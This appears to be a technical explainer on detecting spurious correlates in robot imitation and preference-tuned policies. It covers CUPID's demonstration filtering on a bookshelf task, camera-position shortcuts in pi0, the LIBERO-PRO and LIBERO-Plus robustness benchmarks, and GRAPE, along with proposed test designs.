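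A program can test far more conditions than a person could watch, but testing more conditions also produces more false alarms. ReCCoVER's taxi experiment ran about 141 edited environments. If a physical robot failed 5% of its attempts by bad luck, a single attempt in each of 141 conditions would produce about seven such failures, so the tester has to repeat the failed conditions before looking for a cause. The search will also miss any feature that isn't on its list, and any reliance that doesn't reduce reward in the conditions it tries.

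The studies don't show whether people can fill the first of those gaps by noticing something that nobody had listed. Olson and colleagues' participants chose the missing object from four options, and Huber and colleagues' participants also chose from a list. Olson and colleagues also told everyone that one of the two agents was faulty, so their study can't measure how often people would see a fault in a sound agent.

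A better study would plant a correlate that isn't on any list, include some pairs of agents with no fault, and ask people to describe in their own words what each agent responds to. A tester could then check each answer by editing the feature it names in the game.

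## The book and the white background: tests on robots that learn from images

With a physical robot, a tester has to change the scene by hand, and the policy receives the change through a camera along with everything else in view. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with a planted cue. A robot arm has to take a target book off a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally if the book stands alone, but vertically if another book lies on top, so that the top book doesn't fall.

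The policy learned by imitating demonstrations, not from preferences. The full set of 120 had this composition:

| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Target book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The stacked book is the intended feature, and the background is the spurious correlate. A rule based on the stacked book fits all 120 demonstrations, while a rule that pulls horizontally on a white background and vertically on a dark one fits only 100. The toy boxes always matched in size and colour, but here the background cue is wrong in 20 demonstrations.

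The researchers trained a base policy on a random nine-tenths of the demonstrations. They then tested it with the white background in place, varying only the number and position of other books on the shelves. The policy succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts (44%). When there was a book on top, it often pulled horizontally, and the top book fell.

### Tracing failures back to demonstrations

The direct way to measure a demonstration's effect is to remove it, retrain the policy and count the successes again. For 120 demonstrations, with 25 attempts each, this would take 3,000 attempts on the robot. CUPID instead estimates the effects from a single trained policy using an *influence function*, a formula for how a trained network's output would change if one training example had counted slightly more.

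Let (s, a) be a situation and action from a demonstration, and (s′, a′) a situation and action from a test run. The influence of the first on the second is

I = −∇log π(a′ | s′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(s, a)

where ℓ is the policy's training error on the demonstrated step and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training error. With the minus sign, the last two factors estimate how the network's parameters would shift if training gave that step more weight. The first factor converts this shift into a change in the log-probability of the action the robot took in the test. A positive I means that the demonstration made the action more likely.

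CUPID then adds up these influences over all the steps of a demonstration and a test run, and counts them as good or bad according to how the run ended:

score = average over test runs of (R / T) × Σ I

R is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure, and T is the number of steps in a run.

This invented example has two successful and two failed runs and ignores the division by T. A demonstration with a lone book on white has a total influence of 2 on each success and 5 on each failure, so its score is (2 + 2 − 5 − 5) / 4 = −1.5. A demonstration with a stacked book on white has an influence of 1 on each success and −3 on each failure, so its score is (1 + 1 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2. CUPID would remove the lone-book demonstration before the stacked-book one.

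On the bookshelf task, CUPID removed half the demonstrations. It identified horizontal pulls on a white background as harmful, and removing them made the remaining data more balanced. A new policy trained on that data succeeded in 84% of attempts. The 95% Wilson intervals for the success rate are 27% to 63% before filtering and 65% to 94% after, so luck is unlikely to explain the improvement. The intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

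CUPID's scores are approximate. The policy generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, which makes their exact probabilities hard to compute, so CUPID uses a substitute. CUPID also needs enough test runs. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations settled after 25 to 50 runs in two tasks and 50 to 100 in a harder one, but the physical robot had only 25. However, filtering needs only a rough ranking, with most of the harmful demonstrations below most of the helpful ones.

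### Why a classifier blamed the stacked book

Agia and colleagues compared CUPID with Demo-SCORE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful runs from states in failed ones. Demo-SCORE then keeps the demonstrations that look most like successful runs. In the bookshelf task, the classifier seems to have associated the stacked book with failure.

Treating stacked books as a sign of failure was reasonable given the runs the method received. The policy tended to fail when there was a stacked book, and the background could not distinguish failures from successes because it was white in every test run. But a method that treats stacked books this way will tend to remove the demonstrations that contain them, including the 20 on white that go against the correlation between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls. Removing those 20 would strengthen the correlation.

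The comparison was somewhat unfavourable to Demo-SCORE because the researchers wrote their own version of it and gave it 25 runs from one stage of training, although the method normally uses several. Still, more runs with the same background would not have helped.

CUPID avoids the mistake because it traces the robot's actions back to the demonstrations that made them likely. But it scores whole demonstrations, not features. The harmful demonstrations all had a white background, a lone book and a horizontal pull. The researchers could identify the background as the cause because they had planted it.

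### Adding the dark background to the test

Since the background stayed white, the test shows how well each policy handled white scenes but not what would happen if the background changed. The base policy may have followed the background, or it may have pulled horizontally almost everywhere. The improved policy may have learned to check for a stacked book, or it may have switched to pulling vertically every time, which might also get a lone book off the shelf. Recording the direction of the pull in four scenes would distinguish these rules:

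| Scene | Follows the stacked book | Follows the background | Always horizontal | Always vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book on top, white | Vertical | Horizontal | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Book on top, dark | Vertical | Vertical | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Book alone, white | Horizontal | Horizontal | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Book alone, dark | Horizontal | Vertical | Horizontal | Vertical |

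The last scene matters most for the improved policy, because filtering can't add demonstrations that were never recorded. Suppose filtering removed 40 of the 60 lone-book demonstrations and nothing else. The white background would then appear in 20 pulls of each kind, so it wouldn't predict either one. The dark background would still appear only with vertical pulls, so the policy could still rely on it.

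### Camera position and instructions

Agia and colleagues also tested a policy with far more prior training, Physical Intelligence's π0. It is a *vision-language-action policy*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually train these policies on big collections of demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tune them for a particular robot or task. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on two of their other tasks. It did much better with filtered demonstrations, so its earlier training had not taught it to disregard the bad ones.

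Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, planted a cue in π0's fine-tuning data by filming each of a physical arm's two tasks from a different camera position. They then gave the arm the instruction for one task with the camera in the position used for the other. The arm succeeded in only 20% of these conflict tests and often performed the task that matched the camera position. It scored 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 for this tendency.

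Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. Success in the conflict tests rose to 75%, and the score for the tendency to do the wrong task fell to 0. Using an image generator to show each original task from the other position also helped, with 55% success and a tendency score of 0.15. They acknowledge that their physical experiments were small.

The result with the third object is surprising because the new demonstrations did not include either of the original tasks from the other camera position. A policy could still have fitted all the data by using the camera for those two tasks and the instruction for the third. Using the instruction for all three is simpler, which may be why the policy learned to do so.

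The paper also gives a formula for how strongly two factors are linked when the data consist of two equally large sets with nothing in common. If the factors are independent within each set, their normalised mutual information is

4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies, in bits, of both factors in both sets. The result is 1 if each factor completely determines the other and 0 if they are independent. With one camera position and one task in each set, C is 0 and the result is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks in each set, each entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and the result is 0.33. More variety within each set therefore weakens the link, but some of it remains as long as the sets share nothing.

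More variety can also worsen results. In simulation, the researchers raised the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. A smaller vision-language-action policy, MiniVLA, then failed every conflict test.

These cues were planted, but Xing and colleagues found a similar failure in three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many sources. In a simulated scene, all three were told to put a spoon on a towel but tried to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different parts of the collection. The researchers did not identify which features of the scene led the policies to the can.

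### Varying one factor at a time

The usual benchmark for these policies is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks except for tiny changes in where objects start. A policy can therefore score above 90% while relying on almost anything that stays the same between training and testing.

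In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO while varying seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the policies and five of the factors. The object changes added unfamiliar objects or moved the target, and the instruction changes reworded the task.

| Policy | Unchanged | Background | Objects | Instruction | Camera position | Arm's starting pose |
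|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 25.3 | 31.6 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 81.5 | 59.7 | 37.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 61.0 | 15.8 | 6.6 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 14.5 | 39.4 | 44.2 | 0.3 | 30.2 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 90.4 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 58.3 | 36.7 |

New backgrounds barely affected OpenVLA-OFT but eliminated most of WorldVLA's successes. They came from a collection of 950 textures and, unlike the white and dark backgrounds swapped on the bookshelf, weren't associated with particular tasks in training, so they weren't cues for a wrong action. WorldVLA's drop may therefore reflect general fragility. Despite its small drop, OpenVLA-OFT might still follow a background that had accompanied a different task.

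The instruction is an intended feature, so a policy that behaves almost the same when the instruction changes may be ignoring it. Fei and colleagues checked this by leaving the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without the instruction as with it on the tasks in LIBERO's object group. Its success fell substantially only on the long, multi-step tasks.

They also ran a conflict test. In a scene where the policy had learned to pick up the alphabet soup, they changed the instruction to ask for the tomato sauce, which was also in the scene. Across a series of such changes, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to perform the original task, which they could evidently identify from the scene alone.

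Position was another strong cue. Adding unfamiliar objects did little harm to several policies, including π0, but moving the target reduced success sharply. A moved target also requires a different movement, so failure could come from a lack of skill. Zhou and colleagues provide better evidence by describing where the arm went. Even after small shifts, it reached for the object's usual place. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the gripper closed where the bottle normally stood. These are individual examples, but Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect of distance. OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding once the object had moved more than 0.2 units, while the newer π0.5 continued to succeed until about 0.4.

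Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised movements instead of understanding the tasks. Success fell almost to zero when Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, so the policies must still have used the images in some way, although such unfamiliar input could disrupt any policy. *LIBERO-PRO* is also inconsistent about language. It reports that nonsense instructions barely changed the movements, but elsewhere describes the policies as severely sensitive to slight rewording.

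Scores have risen since these studies. The best of Fei and colleagues' ten policies succeeded in 69.6% of the altered tasks in their final benchmark. Training on more than 20,000 additional varied runs raised a version of OpenVLA-OFT to about 80%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own policy and 85.7% for π0.5. Its policy succeeded on 91.2% of the tasks with reworded instructions, but a policy that ignored instructions could also do well on these. Asking for a different object in the same scene would better test whether a policy follows instructions.

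### Policies tuned on preferences

Training on rewards doesn't necessarily make a policy less fragile. RIPT-VLA, which was trained partly by reinforcement learning, scored within 2 percentage points of OpenVLA-OFT on every change in the table.

*GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tuned OpenVLA on preferences between whole runs. To generate the preferences, a program ranked the runs on whether the task succeeded, how well each stage met criteria written by a language model, and how probable the run already was under the policy. It then paired the best runs with the worst.

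GRAPE has no separate reward model. It treats the reward of a run as proportional to how much more probable the run has become since tuning began. If w is the preferred run, l is the other one and π₀ is the policy before tuning, the loss is

−log σ(β [log π(w)/π₀(w) − log π(l)/π₀(l)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β is a constant. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the policy's own probabilities in place of the reward model's scores.

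Both runs in a pair start from the same state, so in the bookshelf task they would have the same background, and the background could not explain why one was better. But if horizontal pulls won most of the comparisons with a white background, the policy could still learn to pull horizontally whenever the background was white. Ranking runs partly by how probable they already were could also reinforce behavior learned in earlier training.

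Zhang and colleagues tested the policies on a physical robot in 30 tasks. Four were familiar, and the rest involved new surroundings, objects, actions or instructions. Tuning raised the overall success rate from 32.3% to 50.3%, and the rate in familiar tasks from 45% to 67.5%. If each policy had ten attempts per task, which fits the reported percentages, the success rate in unfamiliar tasks rose from about 30% to about 48%. In the tasks with new visual surroundings, the tuned policy succeeded 56% of the time.

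A better policy will usually succeed more often in unfamiliar conditions too. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, accounts for this by comparing each policy with its own performance under normal conditions. In GRAPE's results, the same comparison barely changes with tuning: success in unfamiliar tasks was about 68% of the rate in familiar ones before tuning and 71% after it. The tuned policy was more capable, but these results are not evidence that it relied on different features.

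GRAPE's tests measured success in unfamiliar conditions, but they didn't put an intended feature in conflict with a cue from training. The four bookshelf scenes could be used to test this. A tester would record what the base policy pulls in each scene, then tune one copy on preferences from only the three combinations in the demonstrations, and another on preferences from all four. If the first copy still followed the background and the second did not, the difference would be due to the preference data.

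### Testing on a physical robot

Fei and colleagues' benchmark has 10,030 simulated tasks, while each bookshelf result comes from 25 attempts. Twenty-five attempts were enough to detect an improvement from 44% to 84%. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 44% to 60%, a tester would need about 150 attempts with each policy. Someone has to put the books back after every attempt, so testing all four scenes before and after tuning could take weeks.

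Changing only one thing is also hard. A dark cloth behind the shelf reflects less light onto the books, and the camera may brighten the whole picture to compensate. A book on top of the target hides part of the scene and adds weight. These side effects can combine in unexpected ways; when Fei and colleagues made two changes at once in simulation, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than its results for each change alone would predict. One control is to keep the white background and dim the lights until the books look as dark as they do in front of the cloth. If the robot still pulls as it did before, the change in brightness probably doesn't matter.

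A simulator can restore exactly the same state and run it again with a different background. On a real shelf, the books never return to quite the same positions, and the lighting and the robot may change over the day. If all the white trials came in the morning and all the dark ones in the afternoon, these changes could look like an effect of the background. Randomizing the order of the backgrounds prevents this, and an overlay of the first camera image helps the tester put the books back in nearly the same place.

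The tester can also photograph the shelf, use software to replace the background, and compare the movements the policy predicts for the two images. Everything else in the picture stays the same, and starting both predictions from the same random noise removes another source of variation. The edited image may contain flaws that affect the policy, so the tester should repeat some comparisons with a real cloth.
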